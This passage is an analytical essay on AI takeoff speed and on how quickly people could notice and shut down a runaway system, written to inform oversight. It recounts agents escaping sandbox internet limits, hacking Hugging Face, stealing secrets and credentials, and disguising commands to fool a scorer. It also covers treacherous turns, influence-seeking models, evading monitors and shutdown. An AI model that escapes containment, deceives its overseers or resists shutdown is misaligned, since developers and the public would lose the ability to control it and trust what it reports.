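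Davidson and Hadshar reach their estimate in two ways. The first compares the value of factories' output with the cost of the factories. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so if all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to make this two to four times faster.

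The second method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly costs far more than using existing ones, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but savings on human labour bring it back to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less. They also give the initial doubling time as "a few years" in one place, so their own range is imprecise.

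Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure with much more detailed data. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For an economy with only one product, the calculation is short. Let each dollar of yearly output use up a dollars of materials and d dollars of repairs, and require b dollars of equipment. If everything left over goes into new equipment, output grows each year at the rate

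$$g = \frac{1-a-d}{b}$$

and doubles in (ln 2)/g years. With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.1 for d and 0.5 for b, g is 0.8 and output doubles in about ten months. Binder solved the equivalent problem for about 400 American industries at once.

In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy doubles in about ten and a half months if plants run around the clock. Construction delays and costlier mining and energy lengthen that to 14 months, and if people also consume a good part of the output, it becomes a little over two years. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the original ten and a half months only to 18. None of these figures includes new technology beyond what replaces human workers.

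They also describe an economy already built for growth, in which machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%. Binder finds that if growth starts from the present economy, total output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. These delays matter most for claims about the near future, since a system that appeared tomorrow would start with today's factories.

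Growth could speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past industries that costs halve after every one to five doublings of production. Each halving of costs also halves the doubling time. With an initial doubling time of one year, simple arithmetic gives about two years until doublings take a week if costs fall fastest, and about seven and a half years if they fall slowest. In the slow case, the number of robots would have grown almost 400-millionfold. The total would still be below the limit Davidson and Hadshar calculate from sunlight, about 100 trillion humanoid robots, or 12,000 for every person alive. Weekly doublings are therefore possible in their model, but only after years of obvious growth.

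Limited natural resources are a weaker objection to rapid growth than they seem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times as much with current methods. Binder agrees that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. But other energy sources could replace it, and mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. In any case, these resource limits are years away and have little bearing on what happens in the first week.

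Chips are a more serious problem. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. That is a good answer for an economy already designed to grow fast, but it is less convincing for the next few years, because a product can be a small expense and still be impossible to replace. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it ships only a few dozen a year.

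### Organisms and molecular machines

People who expect a much faster route think a superhuman AI would invent new physical technology within months, weeks or days, possibly using biology, rather than build car plants. Planned Obsolescence describes this view.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), begins with algae as an example of self-copying factories that already exist. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and copy themselves in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble whatever protein the instructions describe. People can already order DNA and have a laboratory put it into cells.

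The supplement argues that a good designer could do much better than evolution, which can keep a change only if it is useful at once. Weak forces hold most proteins in shape, although the same elements can form bonds as strong as those in diamond. An AI might therefore design proteins that build stronger and more precise tools, then use those tools to place atoms directly. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler calculated that machines built this way could copy themselves in about an hour. Robert Freitas showed that waste heat would slow them down on a global scale, but this limit would not protect a city or a country. The machines would not need mines or chip plants, because they could take most of their material from the air.

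A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that engineered creatures could multiply as fast as fruit flies and then merge, through a kind of metamorphosis, into larger animals that can work. Davidson and Hadshar also cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in a day or so, as evidence that small bodies with brains can multiply that quickly. But they concede that nobody can program a fruit fly, and that flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy.

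These arguments show that rapid self-copying is possible, but not how long it would take to design the first machine that does something new. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* acknowledges that early superhuman AI might not be able to build something just because it is physically possible. It suggests that an AI could work out most of the design by thinking, with only a short testing phase, but explicitly calls this a best guess. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anybody has tried to estimate how hard such technologies are to develop, and calls the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence. It suggests that it would be more useful to pick one technology, state what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and work out the steps. Nobody has published such a calculation for molecular machines.

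### Which delays are physical

The main objection to the fast view is that experiments take time. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same online supplement, accepts that this could limit an AI but expects the limit to be weak, because a fast thinker could get more out of existing data, run many rough tests at the same time, or build a device that works whichever theory is right. The supplement's example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because better methods let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. But the example also supports the other side, since the project still took 13 years, including the work of developing those methods.

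Some of the time an experiment takes is spent on physical processes that thinking can't speed up. For example, a culture of cells that doubles once a day needs ten days to grow a thousandfold. An AI could choose cells that grow faster, or skip the culture if it could predict the result. Scientists know the laws that govern atoms well enough to make such predictions in principle, but calculating exactly how a large group of atoms will behave takes far more computing power than anyone has. An AI would have to approximate, and how accurate its approximations could become is probably the most important unknown in the dispute.

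Testing for errors is similar. If a fault appears only after a thousand hours of use, someone has to run the machine for a thousand hours or wear it out sooner, which laboratories often do with heat or stress. An AI that did not care about safety could skip the test, but it would risk wasting everything it had built from a flawed design. The risk is greater with a self-copying machine because each copy inherits the flaw.

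Supply-chain delays mostly depend on how people currently organise work. A ship does take weeks to cross an ocean, but many of the long waits come from permits, queues, contracts and a shortage of workers. MIT reports that the largest American solar companies all told the founder of a robotics start-up that labour shortages were their main limit. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while large factories usually take one to two years, so at least half of the usual time cannot be physically necessary. Chan and colleagues list supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation among the reasons why even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. An AI with enough influence could shorten the supply-chain delays and might ignore the regulations.

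Energy sets a limit that no change in working methods can remove. A power source cannot multiply faster than it can supply the energy to build more of itself. If P is its energy payback time, then, as a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains, P also limits growth. With continuous reinvestment,

$$\text{doubling time} \ge P \ln 2$$

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day pays back its energy in ten days. If all that energy went into making more panels, their number could double every seven days at best. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) puts the payback time of efficient panels in sunny places at just under a year, which allows a doubling time of about eight months. According to Epoch AI, Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. This limit applies only to growth that has to supply its own energy. A small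 project could draw on the existing grid and grow faster for a while.

Physical limits make growth within days very implausible for anything like today's industry. They do not rule it out for a very small, efficient machine once it existed and worked, but someone would first have to invent and test it, and nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

### Using what already exists

Lead times matter only if something new has to be built. The world already has millions of AI chips, as well as factories, laboratories and billions of people who can do manual work. A system could get access to these by paying, by persuading the people in charge, or because a company or government wanted its help. This differs from renting a few servers under a false name because the owners would know what they were providing and might do so gladly.

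A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead might reasonably give its best AI system more computers and authority the same day. Binder thinks restraint would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed automated industry would soon be much richer than one that did not. Chan and colleagues warn that anyone with access to the best systems could use them for targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. A system could also persuade them on its own behalf.

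AI could speed up physical production without robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe workers who carry phones with cameras and microphones while an AI tells each of them what to do. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from people moving out of office work. These factors probably overlap, since firms are well run partly because they have good workers, so tenfold looks high. Spreading the practice would also take time, though a few thousand people could start following good instructions right away.

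This route seriously weakens the argument from lead times. The two years it takes to build a chip plant don't prove that a system could not become powerful in a week, because other plants are already running. The argument still holds for anything the world does not have yet, such as a new kind of weapon or ten times as many chips.

Using existing equipment also has limits. Computers can switch to a new task within minutes, but a car plant takes months to convert. Most useful equipment is already in use, so its owners would have to give up other work, and prices would rise as the system's demand grew. Capacity secured in a large deal may also take months to arrive. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, but more than a gigawatt of that capacity was not due to come online until 2026.

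Many people would also have to agree to help. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes that chip production involves Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, so winning over one government would not secure the supply. People who have agreed to help can also change their minds. Until robots can run power stations and replace worn-out chips, a system that gained control of every data centre would still need human workers to keep the data centres running. That dependence protects people only if enough of the workers would notice a reason to stop and be free to do so.

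### From a thousandth to a half

A system that starts with 0.1% of the world's AI computing power would have to double its share about nine times to reach half. That is a 500-fold increase (log₂ 500 ≈ 9).

| Doubling time | Time to reach half if the world total stays fixed | If the world total doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 1 year | 9 years | Never |
| 2 years | 18 years | Never, and its share shrinks |

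The last column matters because everyone else is building too. A system that adds chips only as fast as they do keeps its 0.1% share. To reach half within three days, it would need a doubling time of eight hours, far shorter than anyone has estimated for building chips and data centres.

A system that gains computing power through agreements need not grow at a steady doubling rate. If an owner of 10% of the world's computing power let the system use all of it, the system's share would jump from 0.1% to about 10% at once, equal to nearly seven doublings. Going from 10% to half would take only a fivefold increase, but several more large owners would have to consent. Some of them would be rivals of the first owner, and all of them would have seen what happened after the first agreement.

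## How fast people can notice, respond and switch a system off

Whether a system that doubles in hours, weeks or months gets out of control depends on the response time R, which is the sum of four delays:

$$R = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

Someone has to notice that something is wrong, find out which system is responsible and who runs it, decide what to do, and do it. The order can vary. A company under attack can block the attacker without identifying it, but the attacker can move on to other targets until its operator stops it. The incidents of 2026 make it possible to measure how long these steps take.

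### The attack on Hugging Face, by date

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 26 May 2026 agents in training had gained internet access they were not supposed to have, and a team at the company saw some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

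On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded that service and took it offline. The next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The attack on Hugging Face's own systems began early on Saturday 11 July. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on its servers, eventually on 41 of them. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. In a later timeline, Hugging Face (2026) counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker and estimated that it had spent roughly two and a half days inside the systems.

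Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system running on an unidentified model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the evaluation runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of those credentials after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

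Containment took longer. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and had shut down all known work with the responsible family of models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and other models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

Two reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the second, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked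 them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they did not assess the company's response.

The lasting damage seems to have been small. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern the evaluation they were trying to pass.

### Where the time went

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
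| First known unauthorised internet access to the alert that led to a shutdown | 54 days |
| First internal data taken from Hugging Face to the attacker's last recorded action | 2.4 days |
| First internal data taken from Hugging Face to OpenAI linking its agents to the attack | 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| The same alert to the shutdown of the last version found | 10 days |

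A system that doubled every three hours would have grown about 600,000-fold in the 2.4 days Hugging Face took to cut it off. If we count from 26 May, when OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet, doubling every 2.7 days would have been enough for a millionfold increase.

The agents were runs that OpenAI itself had started, so they did not multiply like this. More joined the message board when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, but their number could not exceed what it was willing to run. The attack also weakened before anybody intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including most of those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The 2.4 days therefore measure how long Hugging Face took to shut out an attacker that was already weakening.

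OpenAI had more trouble understanding and acting on warning signs than noticing them. Its staff saw part of the activity in May, received an alert in June and found a serious break-in on 5 July, all before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July break-in did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The evaluation also asked agents to hack software, so activity that would look alarming elsewhere was easier to mistake for part of the test.

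Someone with the authority and a reason to stop the runs on 27 June could have done so with existing technology. OpenAI has since promised fixed thresholds for intervening during training and clearer rules about who may pause or end an activity. Those changes should make decisions faster, if staff apply them even when a pause would delay an important project.

Acting quickly matters because a capable system can do a lot while people investigate. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of the servers their test environment ran on. Earlier agents had left keys behind, which stopping those agents would not have removed. Agents based on a different model found these keys on the same day and used them to regain administrator access.

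AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's automated monitoring connected the signals that revealed the attack, and its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the attack records because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so staff ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on Hugging Face's own computers. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

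A second case took even longer to come to light. One of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Until then, the government did not know about it and so could not respond.

### The pauses that followed

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the main model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. On 18 August it announced that it had paused training for two weeks on models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

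On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected this pause to the summer's incidents involving government websites. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in tests.

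These decisions are good evidence that developers could still halt their most advanced systems in the autumn of 2026, even at considerable commercial cost. They are weaker evidence that developers can contain such systems while they are running, since the September escape came after two months of added safeguards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally.

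All the models involved ran on their developers' hardware. The July agents used outside accounts and servers to store files and pass on messages, but they still needed OpenAI's computers to run. If they had installed working copies of themselves elsewhere, stopping the runs at OpenAI would not have ended the incident.

### What can be switched off, and by whom

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it without asking anybody. The July case suggests that a developer can stop the first runs within hours of an alert, but that finding every version takes days even inside one company. The developer loses mostly research time. A shutdown cannot recall data that agents have already sent out or remove what other models have learned from them. The main model in July had trained while agents were using the first message board, and OpenAI thought it necessary to stop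 the models derived from it as well.

Once customers use a model, more people have to act to switch it off. A developer can close accounts and withdraw the model from its own service, but if a cloud company also hosts the model, that company has to remove it too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It began the withdrawal three days after the release and took about 24 more hours to complete it safely. An emergency stop could be faster if the company accepted that customers' services would fail without warning.

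Even after an immediate stop, there may be work to do on customers' computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand. An agent's programs can also keep running after the agent loses access to its model. Some customers' software automatically switches to a competitor's model when the first one is unavailable, so a shutdown by one developer might interrupt an agent for only a few seconds.

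Releasing a model's weights is an especially hard form of Collingridge's dilemma, because nobody can switch off a model everywhere once its weights are public. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove them from people's own computers. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and a recall reached 99.9% of them, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could publish the model again.

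Published weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so governments and cloud companies could still act against large operators. That would be easier for a model that needs a hundred specialised chips than for one that fits on a single graphics card. OpenAI expects downloadable models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. AISI estimated in 2025 that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that gap holds, they would match the July agents between November 2026 and March 2027. Preventing such releases would also take useful tools away from defenders, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

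For unauthorised copies, the owner of each machine has to find and remove the program, or a cloud company or the police have to do it for them. They do not have to find every copy at once. Suppose the number of copies grows by a factor G between one search and the next, and each search removes a share q of them. The population shrinks if

$$G\,(1-q) < 1, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q > 1-\frac{1}{G}$$

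If the copies double every week and searches are two weeks apart, the population grows fourfold between searches (G = 4), so each search has to remove more than 75% of the copies to shrink it. If each search removes 90%, a population of 1,000 would fall below one after eight searches, or 16 weeks. If each removes 70%, the population would grow by a fifth from one search to the next. These figures assume that every copy is equally easy to find. In practice, the first searches would remove the poorly hidden copies, and the share that later searches remove (q) would fall.

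Attempts to shut down ordinary malicious software have had mixed results. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of more than a million infected computers. In April they sent the infected machines a command to delete the program, but by November Emotet was spreading again. Police could seize Emotet's central servers, but copies of an AI model that could plan for themselves would not need central servers.

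| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer | Hours to begin, days to finish | Lost research time | Stolen data, keys, effects on other models |
| At many cloud customers | The developer, cloud companies and customers | From minutes to about a day | Interrupted services | Programs and changes on customers' machines |
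| Anywhere, from published weights | Each person who runs it | Never for all copies | Lost legitimate uses | Every copy that people keep |
| Unauthorised copies | Owners of the machines, cloud companies, police | Probably days for a known copy, months for a network | Disconnecting machines that do other work | Copies nobody finds |

### What governments can order

Most laws about AI emergencies require companies to report incidents, and several of the deadlines are longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, although it has a separate rule for models that deceive their developers. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code for developers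 of the most advanced models allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out.

Some governments can also order a shutdown. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The British government can make temporary emergency regulations under a 2004 law if existing powers are too slow or too weak, but Parliament must approve them within seven days. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the President close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has tested how far that power extends to today's internet.

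These powers are of little use if officials do not know which system to stop. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played National Security Council members advising the President during a simulated worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, RAND told them that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists proper attribution among the main needs the exercise revealed, because attribution would shape the international response. The week was part of the script, so it does not measure how long attribution would take in a real attack.

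A wrong attribution could cause a conflict between states. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the July agents had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it when it disclosed the attack, and learned four days later because OpenAI came forward. A government that suspected a rival of sabotage might not wait that long, or believe the explanation. In September 2026 the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help find the operator sooner, provided the operator knows what its system has done.

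Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. For a runaway within days, governments would need lists of who runs the largest systems, contacts who can be reached at night, and agreed conditions for stopping them. In 2010, the Chicago exchange could halt trading within seconds because the conditions for a halt were already programmed in. No comparable automatic rule covers AI systems across companies.

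### RAND's last resorts

If copies of a hostile AI had spread around the world, stopping them one at a time might take too long. In a preliminary study for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three options that one country could in principle use quickly and on its own: high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

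A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. The pulse can reach only places within the explosion's line of sight. For an explosion at height h above an Earth of radius 𝑅, they make up a share of the surface equal to

$$\frac{h}{2\,(R+h)}$$

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up reaches about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions even if their areas never overlapped. The pulse also weakens with distance, and some data centres have shielding or backup power. In 1962 an American test at that height put out some of Honolulu's streetlights about 1,400 kilometres away and disabled several satellites. Modern societies depend far more on electronics, and large transformers can take years to replace. Hospitals and water systems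 could therefore fail in places where copies of the AI survived.

A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage but would need far more cooperation. In January 2011 Egypt's government took most of the country offline within about an hour by giving orders to a few providers. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD estimated that it cost at least $90 million. The global internet, by contrast, has tens of thousands of separately run networks and no central off switch. Shutting it down would isolate copies of the system from each other but leave them running, and a large data centre could keep working on its internal network. It would also make repairs harder to coordinate, as happened when sites disconnected during the Morris worm.

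The AI tools would search for the rogue system and disable it, or compete with it for computers. This would do the least damage if it worked, but the tools would need access to many of the same machines, and their makers would have to keep them under control too. Welchia, a worm released in 2003, removed another worm from infected computers and installed Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy. A more capable tool might cause less disruption, but it would also be harder to predict.

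Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports RAND's conclusion that none of the three is a reliable solution, and that each brings great uncertainty, severe collateral damage and large practical obstacles. Governments therefore can't count on a last resort to make up for a slow start. This does not show that escaped copies would be unstoppable, because RAND looked at drastic measures against a threat that had already spread worldwide.

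### Pulling the plug

A common reply to warnings of a runaway is that people can just unplug the machine. A commenter on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reasonably asks why OpenAI didn't run its tests on computers with no connection to the internet or to each other. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared service with an internet connection. Cutting that connection would have made the tests slower and less realistic, but it would have blocked the route the agents used.

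Unplugging a system works well when people know where it is running, can reach the switch and want to use it. At OpenAI from May onwards, the first two conditions held, but the people with the authority to switch the system off did not realise they had a reason to. Unplugging is much harder once the weights are public or copies are running on strangers' machines. People may also hesitate because they have come to depend on the system.

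Others claim that shutdown is hopeless, because a system far cleverer than people would foresee and prevent every attempt. A different RAND paper takes the optimistic view that safeguards could protect American infrastructure even against an artificial superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that, if that is right, the same defences would also work against superintelligent systems released by criminals or hostile states. Nobody has been able to test either view on such a system.

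The claim that people couldn't shut a runaway system down in time is wrong for systems like those of 2026. Hugging Face shut out hundreds of cooperating agents, and OpenAI stopped them at the source. Even a very clever system needs chips and power, and it can't resist a shutdown it has had no chance to prepare for. So the claim depends on the system having the time, access and intention to make itself hard to remove before anybody acts.

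The July agents had some of the time and access but apparently little of that intention. They aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the records of their work. In about 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had disguised which command it was running, and the examples they saw were small tests. Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. She expects that within about six months the best agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.

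If that happened, noticing could take months instead of weeks, even if every later stage got faster. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included access details for OpenAI's monitoring tool, which had raised its alarm two hours and forty minutes earlier. A system trying to stay hidden would have had good reason to get those details before the alarm.

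## How control could be lost suddenly without sudden growth

An AI system that already runs almost everywhere could do great harm without first copying itself, earning money or building factories. If companies and governments have installed it on more machines than anyone could switch off in time, it needs no further doublings in the test of growth against response. A change in its behaviour would then be enough for control to be lost, and that change could happen within a day even if the system had taken ten years to spread.

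Evidence that AI grows slowly rules out only one way of losing control suddenly. Many automated systems might fail at the same moment, or a system might behave well until nobody could stop it. People might also lose control without any sudden event, by gradually giving up their influence. Each of these could happen in a takeoff that counts as slow by Christiano's test of world output.

### Many systems failing together

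*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a loss of control that follows years of apparently successful automation. Developers train a model by trying many small variations and keeping those that score well. Some variations may come to pursue influence for its own sake. These would also score well, because doing what developers want is a good way to be given more responsibility. If developers then selected for systems that seem honest, they would partly be selecting for skill at seeming honest.

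Christiano does not know how often this would happen. Training changes a model in small steps, so the model might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending. He still thinks it is very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

For years such systems would mostly be useful. Occasionally one would fail badly, such as an automated company that took its customers' money and vanished. People would broadly understand the danger but find it hard to measure and expensive to reduce. If they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that justified the expense.

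In Christiano's story, people lose control during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail because conditions differ from those in their training. Their failures change conditions further, which causes more systems to fail. Influence-seeking systems also stop cooperating once people could no longer recover, because they then gain more by securing a strong position for the aftermath.

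Engineers call this correlated failure, meaning that several things fail together because they share a cause. A simple formula from nuclear safety shows how much it matters. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause common to all of them, the chance that all fail is about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^{n}$$

Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail at once in one case in a million. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables all three, they will all fail at once in about one case in a thousand. Dung and Mai, researchers at the universities of Bochum and Bonn, apply the same reasoning to methods for keeping AI safe and conclude that combining several helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

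A commenter on Christiano's post warns that the loss of control could be violent. By that stage any effective army would consist largely of machines, so people could not win back control by force even if they were united. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order that is ignored, and the forces they send in response ignore them too.

### A system that waits

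In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called his version the treacherous turn. It assumes that an AI has goals its makers would not accept, knows that they would change or stop it if they found out, and can judge whether they would succeed. While the AI is weak, its best strategy is to behave well, and it acts on its goals once its makers could no longer stop it.

Developers can then learn little from good behaviour in tests, because a loyal system and one waiting for a chance to turn against them would behave alike. Bostrom imagined years in which accidents became rarer as AI improved. Self-driving cars, for instance, would crash less as they got smarter. People would conclude that smarter AI is safer, and those who kept predicting disaster would lose credibility with every success.

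Whether such a system would really wait depends on what it expects to happen to it. Let p₁ be its chance of success if it acts now, p₂ its chance later, and s the chance that it will still be running with the same goals by then. If it cares only about succeeding, waiting is better when

$$s\,p_2 > p_1$$

A system with a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 90% chance later should wait unless s is below about 11%. Developers replace their models every few months, which lowers s and makes a weak, early attempt more likely. People would learn a lot from such an attempt. But a system that would be equally content for a later model to succeed in its place could wait through several generations, provided its successors shared its goals. The system might cause them to share its goals, since Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems working on AI research could "poison" the development of later models.

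How much warning there is also depends on the order in which AI systems learn to seize control, deceive people, and judge whether an attempt would work. If they learn deception and judgement first, their first serious attempt will probably succeed. If their judgement lags behind, they will try too early and fail in public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged what their scorer would read, which suggests that such judgement was still poor in mid-2026.

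A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a bad case for researchers. Suppose every scheming system above a certain ability can reliably hide its scheming, but taking over requires far more ability. Researchers could then study only the schemers too weak to hide, and these may differ from the others in the ways that matter.

### Losing influence a little at a time

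*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published in January 2025, describes how control could be lost without a shock or a deceptive AI. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue.

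Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it. The effects reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer need those workers' taxes. People could end up unable to regain influence through work, votes or argument, even though no system had ever escaped or disobeyed.

The first half of *What failure looks like* adds that machine learning is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, than at pursuing the real aim, which is preventing crime. An automated police force that optimised the measure could suppress complaints and hide its failures. At first people would notice this and improve the measure. Later the system would become too complicated for them to correct without automated help, which would also be pursuing measurable goals. Christiano thinks there may never be a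 moment when people agree that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

People who had obedient AI could ask it to help them spot and stop this trend, so they might not let it run to the end. But competition makes stopping difficult, because Christiano expects that a country that seriously restrained automation would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. The outcome would therefore be a failure of cooperation between people, which treaties or shared rules could in principle prevent.

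The periods in the table are rough readings of the three arguments, since none of them comes with a forecast.

| Version | Build-up | Moment of loss | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Years of automation | Hours to weeks, during a shock | Isolated failures, and fewer ways of working without AI |
| Treacherous turn | Until resistance would fail | Minutes to months, at a time the system chooses | Clumsy attempts by weaker systems, perhaps none by the strongest |
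| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | None | A falling share of income from work, and decisions that officials can't explain or reverse |

A claim that control could vanish "within days" may therefore be right about the last stage of a process that takes many years. In that case, most of the useful time to respond comes before the first harmful act.

### When switching off costs too much

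People can lose control of a system that still has a working off switch, if using the switch becomes so expensive that nobody does. Suppose a shutdown costs C, and leaving the system on would cause harm H with probability p. Shutting down is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

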